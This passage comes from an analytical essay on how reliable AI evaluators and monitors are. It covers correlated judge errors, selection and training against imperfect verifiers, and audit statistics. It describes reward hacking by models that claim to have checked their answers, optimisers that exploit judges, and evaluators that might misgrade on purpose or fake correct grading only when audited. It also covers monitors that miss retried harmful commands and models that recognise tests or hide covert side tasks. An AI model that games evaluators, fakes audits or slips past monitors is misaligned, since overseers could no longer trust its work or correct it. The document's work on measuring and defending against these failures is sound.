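Li and colleagues count a judge trained on another model's output as related to that model, but in their inheritance experiment the data writer had learned from the judge. The reviewer in the first row has instead learned from the writer. Familiar style and shared mistakes, discussed earlier, are reasons to expect favouritism in this case too, but Li and colleagues didn't measure it.

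A reviewer most certainly inherits a bias when the bias is in its training labels, which requires no hidden signal. If a reviewer is trained on a large model's verdicts, and that model passes 15% of the faulty programs written by its own model family but 5% of those written by others (invented figures), a reviewer that learned the verdicts perfectly would repeat both rates. Testing it on more of the large model's verdicts would not reveal the bias, because a perfect copy would score 100%. Finding the bias would require running the programs or using labels from another source.

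Subliminal transfer is less certain in this case, because a small model can't start from the same parameters as a much larger one. Tang and colleagues found that their 160-million-parameter model passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. The experiment tested only animal preferences in tiny models, but it suggests that the risk is greater when the company makes its reviewer by fine-tuning a copy of the coding model. The copy would also inherit any leaning from the coding model's pretraining, like the one toward "Freedom" or "Love". Starting from another company's model would replace that leaning with a different one.

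A company could also have a convincing argument that the reviewer is unable to misgrade deliberately, but no such argument for the large model whose verdicts it was trained on. If the large model could misgrade deliberately, it could approve certain faults in the work it graded, and the reviewer would learn to approve them too, as if an attacker had tampered with its training. An audit of the reviewer's capabilities would not detect this, because the planning took place in the large model.

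## How undirected errors add up

An evaluator that can't plan can't time its mistakes to do the most harm. This is the best reason to think undirected errors are less dangerous than deliberate ones, and it means random sampling should find them. Suppose 2% of an evaluator's verdicts are false passes, spread over its ordinary work. An audit of 200 verdicts will include at least one about 98% of the time. If a scheming evaluator instead passes one carefully chosen bad answer in 10,000 verdicts, the same audit will include it only about 2% of the time. *Can we safely automate alignment research* (Carlsmith, 2025) separates the two problems similarly, discussing how to evaluate the work of AIs that aren't working against humans before turning to scheming.

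The argument assumes that the errors stay spread out. They do if people read each verdict once and nothing changes in response. But developers also average verdicts, use them to pick one answer from many, and train models on them.

### Averaging

Suppose an evaluator's scores are off by a fixed bias b plus a random amount with variance s² (the average squared size of the random part). The expected squared error of an average over n scores is then

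b² + s²/n

If an evaluator has a bias of half a point and a typical random error of two points per score, the bias and the typical random error in its average score are equal after 16 scores. After 1,600 scores, almost all the remaining error is bias.

Developers often use a panel of different evaluators in the hope that their errors will cancel. How much this helps depends on the correlation r between the errors, which is 0 if the evaluators err independently and 1 if they always err together. If each of k evaluators has error variance s², the variance of the panel's average is

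s² (r + (1 − r)/k)

A larger panel shrinks the second term but not the first. Five independent evaluators would reduce the variance to 0.20 s², but at r = 0.6, five evaluators reduce it only to 0.68 s², about what one and a half independent evaluators would achieve. Even a thousand couldn't get it below 0.60 s². A larger panel also doesn't reduce a constant bias that all its members share, which isn't part of this variance.

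A correlation of 0.6 between errors is realistic for the best evaluators. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the same 400 pairs of answers with known winners. Their average accuracy was 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The errors of three Gemini models were about as correlated, so choosing judges from different developers didn't help. The main test used ten judges, made from five smaller open models with two prompts each. Their errors had a correlation of only 0.21, so they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

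The "effective number" of judges measures how much independent information a panel has, not how often it is right. A panel of strong and weak judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates.

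The panel still had some value, because the nine judges' average accuracy was only about 67.5% (calculated from their published error rates) and a developer without reference labels wouldn't know which judge was best. But the judges' agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, since 29 of the 319 labels they gave unanimously were wrong. Some of those 29 may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

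Correlation can also make a small difference between two systems look reliable. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a test that counted every judge's vote as separate evidence found a significant winner, but a test that counted each question once did not.

### Choosing one answer from many

Suppose an evaluator passes 10% of wrong answers, and a generator tries 20 wrong answers to a question. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. The evaluator correctly rejects about 90% of these answers, but the user sees only an answer that passed.

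Usually some of the generator's answers are right. If 20% are right, and the evaluator passes 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, then out of every 100 answers it passes 18 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so 69% of the passes are correct. Generating more answers makes it more likely that something passes but doesn't raise the 69%. False fails are less serious here because they only make the search longer. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) derives this asymmetry for selection in general.

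The share of passes that are correct falls as questions get harder. Suppose an evaluator passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If only 1% of the generator's answers are right, the evaluator passes 9 right answers and 99 wrong ones out of every 1,000, so about 8% of its passes are correct. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern with mathematical problems, where passes were more likely to be false when the model had needed more attempts. *NOVA* (2026) applies the same reasoning to automated discovery, where invalid findings can enter the record faster than valid ones once new discoveries become rare.

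An experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows how much each kind of error worsens the selection of answers. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 school maths questions, and verifiers of varying quality (evaluators that return pass or fail) picked one answer per question.

| How the answer was chosen | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| At random | 20.9% |
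| Most common answer, no verifier | 45.5% |
| Perfect verifier | 77.2% |
| 10% of its verdicts flipped at random | 53.1% |
| 30% flipped | 28.7% |
| 50% flipped | 21.1% |
| Verifier that checks only the format | 21.3% |

Random error can therefore harm selection. A verifier with 30% of its verdicts flipped did worse than taking the most common answer without a verifier. The format checker was consistent, but what it checked had little to do with correctness, and it did no better than a coin toss.

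Grading an answer several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random errors. If each verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong and the mistakes are independent, the majority of three verdicts is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But an evaluator may accept a particular wrong answer on most attempts, and then voting makes the error more likely. A wrong answer that passes a single grading 70% of the time passes a majority of three 78% of the time and a majority of five 84% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) states more generally that repeated voting increases false acceptances when most wrong answers fool most judges.

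### Training on the evaluator's scores

Training a model on an evaluator's verdicts makes the model more likely to write whatever passed, so selection on one question carries over to the next. Whether the evaluator's errors do damage depends on whether the model can learn to cause them.

Random errors mostly slow training. Suppose an evaluator fails 10% of right answers and passes 10% of wrong ones, regardless of their content. A right answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so right answers still earn more, but their advantage shrinks from 1 to 0.8. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the advantage in general is 1 minus the false-pass rate minus the false-fail rate.

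Now suppose the 10% of wrong answers that the same evaluator passes are the ones that end with a claim that the author has checked them. A wrong answer with the claim earns 1, more than the 0.9 that a right answer earns on average without it. On questions the model can't solve, adding the claim is the surest way to be rewarded. As the model adds the claim to more of its wrong answers, the false-pass rate climbs from 10% toward 100%, even though the evaluator hasn't changed.

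*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a similar exploit. The researchers searched training outputs for responses that claimed to be correct or to have met the rubric, then had another model regrade them. The original judge gave these responses an average score of 0.83, and the second model gave them 0.42. The second model was also an AI evaluator, so its average can't be taken as the true one, but a gap this large is unlikely to come only from a difference in strictness.

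A model learns to exploit an evaluator's error only if the error is reliable enough. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models against verifiers with planted rules that passed wrong answers. When one such rule, triggered by "python", always worked, training collapsed. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the model stopped exploiting it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) also found, in controlled arithmetic experiments, that the damage depended on the pattern of the errors and not their overall rate. A developer who knows only that an evaluator is 95% accurate therefore can't tell whether it is safe to train on.

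A bias that adds one point to every answer's score harms neither training nor rankings. To detect harmful bias, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model's outputs during training with a second, stronger judge from another family. If the training judge's scores rise while the second judge's fall, the model is learning to exploit the training judge's errors, because a constant difference in strictness can't make the scores move in opposite directions.

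If the rubric is incomplete, a better evaluator removes only part of the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with strong judges and then had judges compare whole answers without the rubric. Even the best result, from a model trained on science questions, was a win rate of only 37.6% against the same model before training.

### An evaluator with the last word

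Developers can also optimise against an evaluator without training, by letting one model rewrite another's instructions and keeping the version the evaluator scores highest. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, ran such loops in production for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. He argues that an occasionally wrong evaluator is serviceable until it has final authority over an optimiser, which will find the evaluator's errors and build on them rather than average them out.

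Three of his cases show what he means:

- A judge checked whether an agent's reasons matched those of human reviewers. The optimiser wrapped every reason in stock phrases that the judge favoured, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The agent was no better at finding defects.
- A data error had marked an unlawful contract as compliant. The agent rightly flagged it and lost marks, so the optimiser deleted the agent's correct rules about tax clauses.
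- An optimiser replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, after which the judge's replies contained no ratings. The software silently filled in 3 out of 5 for each missing rating. Because human ratings clustered near 3, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty rubric.

Only the first case involves a mistake in a judge's own verdicts. The others came from a wrong label and a fault in the surrounding software. They support the broader claim that an optimiser will exploit an error anywhere in the scoring, but they don't show that language models are worse than other sources of scores.

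The paper's closest thing to an experiment is Wahi's attempt to improve a judge of code quality over six rounds. At first, the judge's ratings exactly matched the reference labels on 46.3% of 54 code repositories. Over four rounds of rewriting the rubric, the match rate stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%. In the last round, Wahi made the judge write its reasons before its score, and the rate rose to 51.9%. He concludes that constraining how a judge answers works better than advising it on what to value.

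That conclusion rests on very few cases. The judge matched the reference labels on 25 of the 54 repositories at the start, 23 after the fifth round and 28 at the end. Each count was measured only once, and a model had supplied 39 of the 54 labels. The experiment also doesn't test the claim about authority. To do that, Wahi would have had to run the same loop twice, once with the judge's approval final and once with another check able to overrule it, and compare both results against human labels.

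His logs contain some evidence on this point. In roughly fifty iterations, an AI reviewer approved six changes that then lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Re-running the tests caught all six, and the system undid them. If the reviewer's approval had been final, the changes would have stayed in place.

### Shared errors in research

Re-running tests helps only where tests exist. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research into whether the next generation of AI is safe. People and agents combine the findings to estimate the probability that the next model isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the model helps assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the first agents aren't scheming, the plan could end with a misaligned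 model in use and everyone confident that it is safe.

They give two routes to this outcome. In the first, individual findings are wrong in ways nobody notices. Much of the research depends on questions with no clear test, such as how far results from a small, deliberately misaligned model apply to a much larger one. Human judgement on these questions can be systematically wrong, and training agents for human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. The human reviewer is then in the same position as the evaluator that the model learned to satisfy by claiming to be correct.

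In the second route, each finding is sound but people combine them badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming but all assume the same theory of how models behave. For illustration, if each paper independently had a 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten were misleading would be about one in ten million. But if the shared theory had a 5% chance of being wrong, and all ten papers would be misleading if it were, that chance would be at least 5%.

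In most fields, later experiments expose such mistakes. Here, the release of the misaligned model might expose them. Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment, and they accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. One of their examples, GPT-5.5 claiming to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples, is a failure that testers had already found.

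One commenter on the online summary of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* expected people to discount AI-written research out of distrust, so that millions of papers might move their beliefs only as much as thousands of human ones would. The harm would then be lost productivity, not false confidence. This is plausible for careless errors, but giving each paper less weight doesn't fix an assumption the papers share, since a thousand papers that depend on one theory all fail if that theory is wrong.

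Another commenter, who works on verifying physical AI systems, thought the difficult part was narrower than the paper implies because, with scheming set aside, ordinary checks can catch many kinds of failure once someone has identified them. The commenter conceded that this doesn't help with combining correlated evidence.

A third commenter supported the paper's worry with the example of how mortgage-related securities were priced before 2008. Analysts estimated correlations from years in which house prices had only risen, so each model looked reasonable, but the combined estimate was badly wrong when prices fell. Correlations between AI judges are likewise measured on a particular benchmark, and may be higher on the unfamiliar cases that matter most.

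### Which uses can tolerate undirected errors

A scheming evaluator would direct its errors toward the worst cases. Even when the evaluator has no plan, an optimiser searching for answers that the evaluator will pass can push the errors partly in that direction. The result is usually less bad, because the optimiser selects answers that pass with little effort rather than those that do the most damage, and it has no incentive to behave differently during an audit. But a false-pass rate measured on a sample from before the optimisation may be a poor estimate of the rate afterwards, so auditors have to sample what the optimised model is producing now.

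If a monitor misses 2% of an agent's harmful commands and the agent accidentally issues five in a year, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10%, whereas a scheming monitor could pass all five. But if the agent rephrases a blocked command and tries again, up to 50 times, the chance that it gets through is 64%, assuming the monitor's misses are independent. In this case, blocking retries would improve safety more than proving that the monitor can't scheme.

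Undirected errors are tolerable when an evaluator decides which of 5,000 bug reports a person should read first, or suggests code changes that must still pass thorough tests. They are also tolerable when the evaluator ranks systems by average score, if its bias affects all the systems equally or the developer can measure and correct it. In these uses, either no process is searching for the evaluator's mistakes or another check catches them before they matter.

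Undirected errors are much less tolerable when an evaluator's pass is the last check on an answer chosen from many attempts, or when its scores are the reward in training. An irreversible decision needs a very low false-pass rate even if nobody is searching for a pass, because one false pass is enough to cause harm. The worst case is a safety assessment that combines many AI verdicts on questions no one can test before release. The verdicts may share errors, reviewers may miss those same errors, and there may be no chance to correct them afterwards.

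## Assurance needed beyond inability

An inability argument makes an evaluator's good test results easier to believe, because an evaluator that can't plan can't fake a test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that an evaluator is sound, a 30% chance that it has an ordinary bias that makes 5% of its verdicts wrong, and a 10% chance that it is faking, meaning it grades correctly whenever someone checks. The developer audits 300 verdicts and finds no errors. A sound or faking evaluator would produce that result, but a biased one would do so only about once in five million audits.

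| Evidence | Sound | Biased | Faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Clean audit only | 86% | about 0% | 14% |
| Inability argument only | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Both | about 100% | about 0% | 0% |

The last row looks so good because the example allows only three possibilities. A real evaluator could also have a fault that 300 cases were too few to reveal, or that appears only in material unlike the audited cases.

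Developers who use the newest models as evaluators can't easily argue that the models are too limited to fake a good performance in an audit. Nolan's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring found no sandbagging. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

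A small, weak evaluator avoids this problem, but it may still grade differently in tests than in actual use because the material is different.

### What a clean sample shows

If a share p of an evaluator's verdicts are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen verdicts contain no errors is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

Upper bound = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

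If auditors find no errors in 300 verdicts, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. With no errors in n verdicts, the bound is roughly 3/n, so 3,000 error-free verdicts would lower it to about 0.1%. If the auditors find three errors among the 300, the bound rises to about 2.6%.

The bound applies only to the kind of case the auditors sampled. Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are harmful and a developer wants to know how often the monitor passes a harmful one. A random sample of 300 actions will contain about six harmful ones. If the monitor catches all six, the upper bound on its false-pass rate is still 39%. The developer could plant harmful actions to get a larger sample, but the monitor might treat them differently from actions that it or a related model had just produced.

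Auditors can also sample only the evaluator's passes. If 300 random passes all turn out to be right, at most about 1% of its passes are likely to be wrong. That is good enough for sorting bug reports, but if an evaluator passes a million answers a month and its verdicts are final, a 1% error rate still allows up to about 10,000 false passes a month.

A second evaluator can make the same audit more efficient. Suppose it regrades 10,000 passes and flags 200 as doubtful. People check all 200 flagged passes and a random 300 of the other 9,800. If they find 40 errors among the flagged passes and none among the rest, the total number of errors is at least 40 and probably below 140, or 1.4% of the 10,000. The second evaluator doesn't have to be reliable for this to work, because people check a random sample of what it didn't flag.

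A random sample of 300 inputs cannot rule out rare faults. If one input in 100,000 triggers a fault, the sample has about a 0.3% chance of including such an input, and auditors would need about 300,000 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Over a million verdicts, the fault would still occur about ten times. If someone planted the fault and knows the trigger, they can set it off as often as they like, so its frequency in ordinary work is a poor measure of the danger.

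### Correcting a pass rate

Developers often use an evaluator to estimate what share of a model's answers are right. The evaluator's errors distort this estimate, but a developer who knows how often each kind of error occurs can correct it. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the evaluator passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. Then

Observed pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

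Solving for the true rate gives

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If an evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 passes 70% of a chatbot's answers, the share that are actually right is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.75, or about 67%. Of 1,000 answers, about 667 would be right. The evaluator would pass about 633 of those and 67 of the 333 wrong ones, or 700 in total.

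*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The paper shows that raw scores are too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. With the error rates in the example, the dividing line is 80% of answers right. The raw score also shrinks the differences between chatbots, so two that get 60% and 70% of answers right would score 65% and 72.5%.

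The correction depends on accurate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which require a calibration set of answers graded by both the evaluator and people. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for the limited size of both the calibration set and the test set. Suppose the developer in the example calibrates with 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. By their formula, the true rate is probably between about 62% and 72%, even if the evaluator has graded an unlimited number of test answers. Only more human labels could narrow this range further. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labelled answers of each kind, then collecting more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

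They also show that the corrected score stays unbiased when the proportion of right answers differs between the test and calibration sets, provided the evaluator's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right. Self-preference violates that condition. Suppose the evaluator's sensitivity is 0.95 on all answers, but its specificity is 0.80 on other models' answers and 0.60 on its own. If it passes 70% of its own answers, the true rate is 0.30 / 0.55, or about 55%. A developer who calibrated on other models' answers would report about 67%.

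### When error rates depend on whose answers they are

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when a developer estimates the evaluator's error rates once and applies them to two different models. He compared the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on maths and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B acted as judges. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

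| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw verdicts | Corrected with shared error rates | Corrected separately for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the raw verdicts put it well behind. The shared correction made this false gap nearly twice as large when Gemma 4 was the judge and 2.6 times as large when Mistral Large was. These wrong results all had confidence intervals that excluded zero, so a developer would have had no statistical reason to doubt them.

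The shared correction did so badly because it divides by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is 1 for a judge that makes no mistakes and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch between the assumed error rates and the real ones.

The Gemma 4 judge underrated Gemma 3, its own relative, and the unrelated Mistral judge made nearly the same mistake, so favouritism doesn't explain this result. A judge's error rate can therefore differ between the models it grades even when it doesn't favour its own family, and developers who have ruled out self-preference still need to check for these differences.

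The method in the last column starts from human labels on each model's own answers and uses the evaluator only to refine the result. Suppose people find that 60% of 200 answers from a chatbot are right. The evaluator passes 72% of those 200, but only 70% of another 10,000 answers from the same chatbot. The larger set therefore seems slightly worse, so the method lowers the 60% by part of the two-point difference, perhaps to 58.4%. The adjustment is smaller when the evaluator is less reliable, and a useless evaluator leaves the human result almost unchanged.

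The correction worked well in maths. In biology it identified the better model but overstated its lead, so it doesn't fully fix the results when the evaluator is poor. It also needs labels for every model under comparison, which doubles the labelling when comparing two.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with confidence intervals, before trusting any comparison, and making a weaker claim if J is low or differs between the models. Even a good J doesn't guarantee a correct comparison. In maths, the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges, but the shared correction still produced a false lead for Qwen. Fiedler also warns that if the calibration answers differ from the answers the evaluator grades later, the result may be biased in ways these checks won't detect.

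A corrected score estimates an average, so it doesn't fix individual verdicts. A developer can use it to compare chatbots. But knowing that a monitor has a specificity of 0.80 doesn't stop a harmful command the monitor has passed, and a model in training still receives the uncorrected reward for each answer.

### A test for each cause

Calibration measures how often an evaluator errs, but it doesn't identify the cause. Developers need to know the cause to predict where else the errors will appear, and different causes call for different tests.

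| Possible cause | Test | What the test can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for its own answers | Replace the evaluator's losing answers with other models' losing answers | Whether the two losing answers were equally bad |
| Reaction to a stated author | Hide or shuffle names, labels and filenames | Whether the evaluator responds to the writing style |
| Self-attribution bias | Have it rate what it has just produced, in the same conversation and in a new one | Which of the two ratings is right, unless there are reference labels |
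| Proxy criterion | Use data in which the suspected feature no longer goes along with quality | Proxies that nobody suspected |
| Inherited disposition | Check records of the training data and of the models that wrote it | Traits carried by data that looks harmless |
| Mistakes shared with the graded model | Have an evaluator from an unrelated family regrade a sample | Mistakes that both families make |
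| Planted trigger | Search the training data and restrict who can change it | Triggers that nobody knows to search for |

Testing whether an evaluator favours its own output takes more cases when the evaluator is more accurate. If it passes 40% of its own wrong answers and 20% of other models', about 80 wrong answers from each source give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 5% and 3%, the developer needs about 1,500 from each for the same chance. Wrong answers from a strong model are also harder to find.

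**Shifted data.** The evaluator that passes any answer with citations was 90% accurate on ordinary data. A developer could expose it by testing it on 300 answers divided equally into four groups: right with citations, right without, wrong with and wrong without. Its accuracy would fall to 50%. In a random sample of 300 answers from the ordinary data, only about 30 would be right without citations or wrong with them.

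Testing suspected features one at a time is practical, but ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, so developers could easily miss that an evaluator favours answers only when they are both long and confident. Developers can find features to test by reading the evaluator's mistakes in an ordinary audit.

Records of training data are most useful when someone can search them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an investigation of overly aggressive actions by the model, such as deleting files without permission. In some cases, the researchers found the responsible training data by searching for key phrases or commands from the unwanted behaviour. They had much more difficulty linking changes in behaviour to general mechanisms inside the model. This suggests records can explain specific habits, such as always passing answers that contain a stock phrase, better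 than broad leanings.

Outsiders usually have much less information. According to their card, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were trained partly on synthetic data generated by other models. A customer who wants an evaluator unrelated to the models it will grade needs to know which models those were. Even complete records wouldn't settle the matter, because a preference can pass from one model to another through number sequences in which a classifier finds almost nothing unusual.

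**Evaluators from unrelated families.** Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check the company's Claude graders on a subsample of 250 prompts. The GPT-5 and Claude grades differed most for Meta's Llama 4. People who examined the discrepancies found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request. The disagreements were useful because they showed people which grades to check, although in these cases GPT-5 seems to have made the error.

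Agreement between graders is harder to interpret than disagreement because strong evaluators from different developers make many of the same mistakes. Even if a second grader agreed with the first on all 250 prompts, that would be weaker evidence than 250 human labels.

### Methods that reduce self-preference

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured self-preference in 20 models and then tried to reduce it by changing the prompt. The models answered 100 general questions, and two reference judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their scores were within 0.25 points out of 10. They counted how often each model chose its own answer over an equally good one in both orders of presentation, and subtracted a baseline calculated from comparisons between other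 models' answers.

Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral. The scores ranged from +0.31 for Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Sonnet 4.5 slightly favoured itself when Pombal and colleagues used it to grade against rubrics, so a developer should test an evaluator in the format it will use.

Yang and colleagues call judges that can recognise good answers but still favour their own "Machiavellian". The word implies calculation, but the experiment recorded only the models' choices, and a judge biased toward its own style would make the same ones. The baseline doesn't rule this out, because it uses pairs of other models' answers in both roles and so mostly measures how consistently a judge chooses, whatever its preferences.

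The notion of equal quality is also rough. More than half the time, the two reference judges' scores for the same answer differed by more than 0.25 points. In a check on 1,000 answers chosen to be hard to separate, three human experts' groupings matched the automatic classification of pairs about 80% of the time.

The researchers tried to reduce the bias by having judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority of the five deciding the verdict. Across four judges with strong self-preference, the bias fell by 31.5% on average. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three was much smaller, somewhere between 10% and 19% depending on how the average was calculated. LongCat's remaining bias was about 0.09, still above the researchers' cutoff of 0.08 for a large bias. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning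 before the verdict was less effective and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

The five-part prompt did not noticeably reduce the judges' ability to pick the better of two very unequal answers, so it seems worth using where a developer can accept longer outputs, though it doesn't make a biased evaluator neutral.

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts the ratings after several judges have compared the same models. The ratings use Elo, a system from chess in which a player gains more points for beating a stronger opponent. A small neural network sets how much each comparison counts, based on how similar each answer is to the judge's own answer to the same question. It can replace a clear win with a partial one. The network learns, without human labels, to bring each judge's ratings closer to the judges' collective ratings.

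Before the adjustment, judges rated themselves between 21% lower and 56% higher than the other judges rated them. Afterwards, the range was 15% lower to 4% higher. The judges' average correlation with human rankings also rose from 0.65 to 0.81 on 100 open-ended questions that weren't in the training data. Of these two results, only the rise in correlation is evidence of accuracy, because the training aimed to make the judges agree.

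Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reinforce a bias that most of the judges share. If four judges add a point to long answers and a fifth doesn't, the adjustment would push the fifth toward the others' mistake. Zhang and colleagues also expect an unusually accurate judge to lose some accuracy. The method is therefore best suited to biases that differ from judge to judge, such as self-preference, and can't be relied on to correct biases that come from shared training data.

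### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic's system cards report tests of whether models favour themselves when grading. In the test of stated authorship that *Section 4b* summarises, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview showed equally little favouritism, Sonnet 4.6 showed more, and Haiku 4.5 showed the most. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so an evaluator chosen partly because it was too weak to scheme would have done worse on this test than the larger models.

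The test covers only one row of the table above. It measures how the models react when told who wrote the transcript, so it doesn't show whether they favour transcripts that sound like their own or accept mistakes they would also have made. The more recent card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a separate section on "self-recognition bias" among its honesty tests.

*Section 4a*, the companion to *Section 4b*, summarises a broad automated audit of Mythos Preview with 2,300 sessions. Self-serving bias was at a new low, and where it appeared, it reflected reluctance to disparage Anthropic more than loyalty to the model. Signs that the model recognised an evaluation rose by about 30% compared with Opus 4.6, which makes the audit's good results slightly harder to interpret.

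Anthropic has also published a benchmark for self-preferential bias, which it ran on 16 frontier models. It produced the benchmark with Bloom, a tool that writes and runs tests for a chosen behaviour. According to Anthropic, each set of tests has 100 conversations, and a conversation counts as showing the behaviour if it scores at least 7 out of 10. Claude Opus 4.1 was the evaluator at every stage, so a Claude model helped decide whether other Claude models favoured themselves. If Opus 4.1 were lenient toward them, the benchmark would understate their bias, and repeating the test three times, as Anthropic did, wouldn't correct this.

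Commentators have raised the same problem about the system cards as a whole. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, points out that the evaluators come largely from one model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, relays a similar concern from Peter Wildeford, who noted that Opus 4.6 or other Claude models did much of the evaluation of Opus 4.6. Under time pressure, Anthropic had also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that ran its evaluations.

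Developers can reasonably argue for using their own models as graders, because these are among the best available. A weaker model from another company might add more errors by missing real problems than it removes by being less biased. But a developer can check its graders without replacing them. It can send a random sample of their verdicts to a rival's model and to people, as Anthropic partly did for political bias, and publish separate error rates for its own models' outputs and other models' outputs.

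### Who supplies the reference labels, and what they cost

Calibration and most of the tests in the table require reference labels. Reliable labels are easiest to get when the work can be run. If a program passes thorough software tests, no person or model has to judge whether it works. But software tests can be incomplete, and they don't exist for essays or safety arguments.

Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 for model labels from the two reference judges on their 2,000 answers. They estimated that human labels would have cost $5,000 to $7,500, assuming three annotators for each answer, two to three minutes for each annotation and pay of $25 an hour. At those rates, an audit of 300 verdicts would cost $750 to $1,125, which most companies could afford. Labelling the 300,000 cases needed for a good chance of catching a one-in-100,000 fault would cost at least $750,000.

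Expert labels cost far more. If a security engineer earning $150 an hour needs an hour to decide whether a patch is safe, 300 labels cost $45,000, and a second opinion doubles that. A developer can save money by having experts label only the cases where tests or cheaper graders disagree, provided the experts also label a random sample of the rest.

Using models as the reference saves most of the cost, but the results then depend on whether those models can be trusted. Yang and colleagues reduced the risk of favouritism by excluding the reference judges' families from the 20 models they tested. A developer can do the same, but it also needs to know whether the models under test learned from the reference judges' outputs. If they did, preference leakage would bring the favouritism back through the labels.

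Human labels have weaknesses too. People may reward lists or a confident tone, and an evaluator that shares these preferences will then look accurate. In Yang and colleagues' check, agreement among the three experts was substantial but far from complete (0.64, where 1 is perfect). Labellers should preferably not see the evaluator's verdict before giving their own, because they may defer to it. They should also have no stake in the evaluator looking good. Outside evaluators who work inside a developer, as Anthropic plans, could supply such labels if they have time to grade cases themselves.

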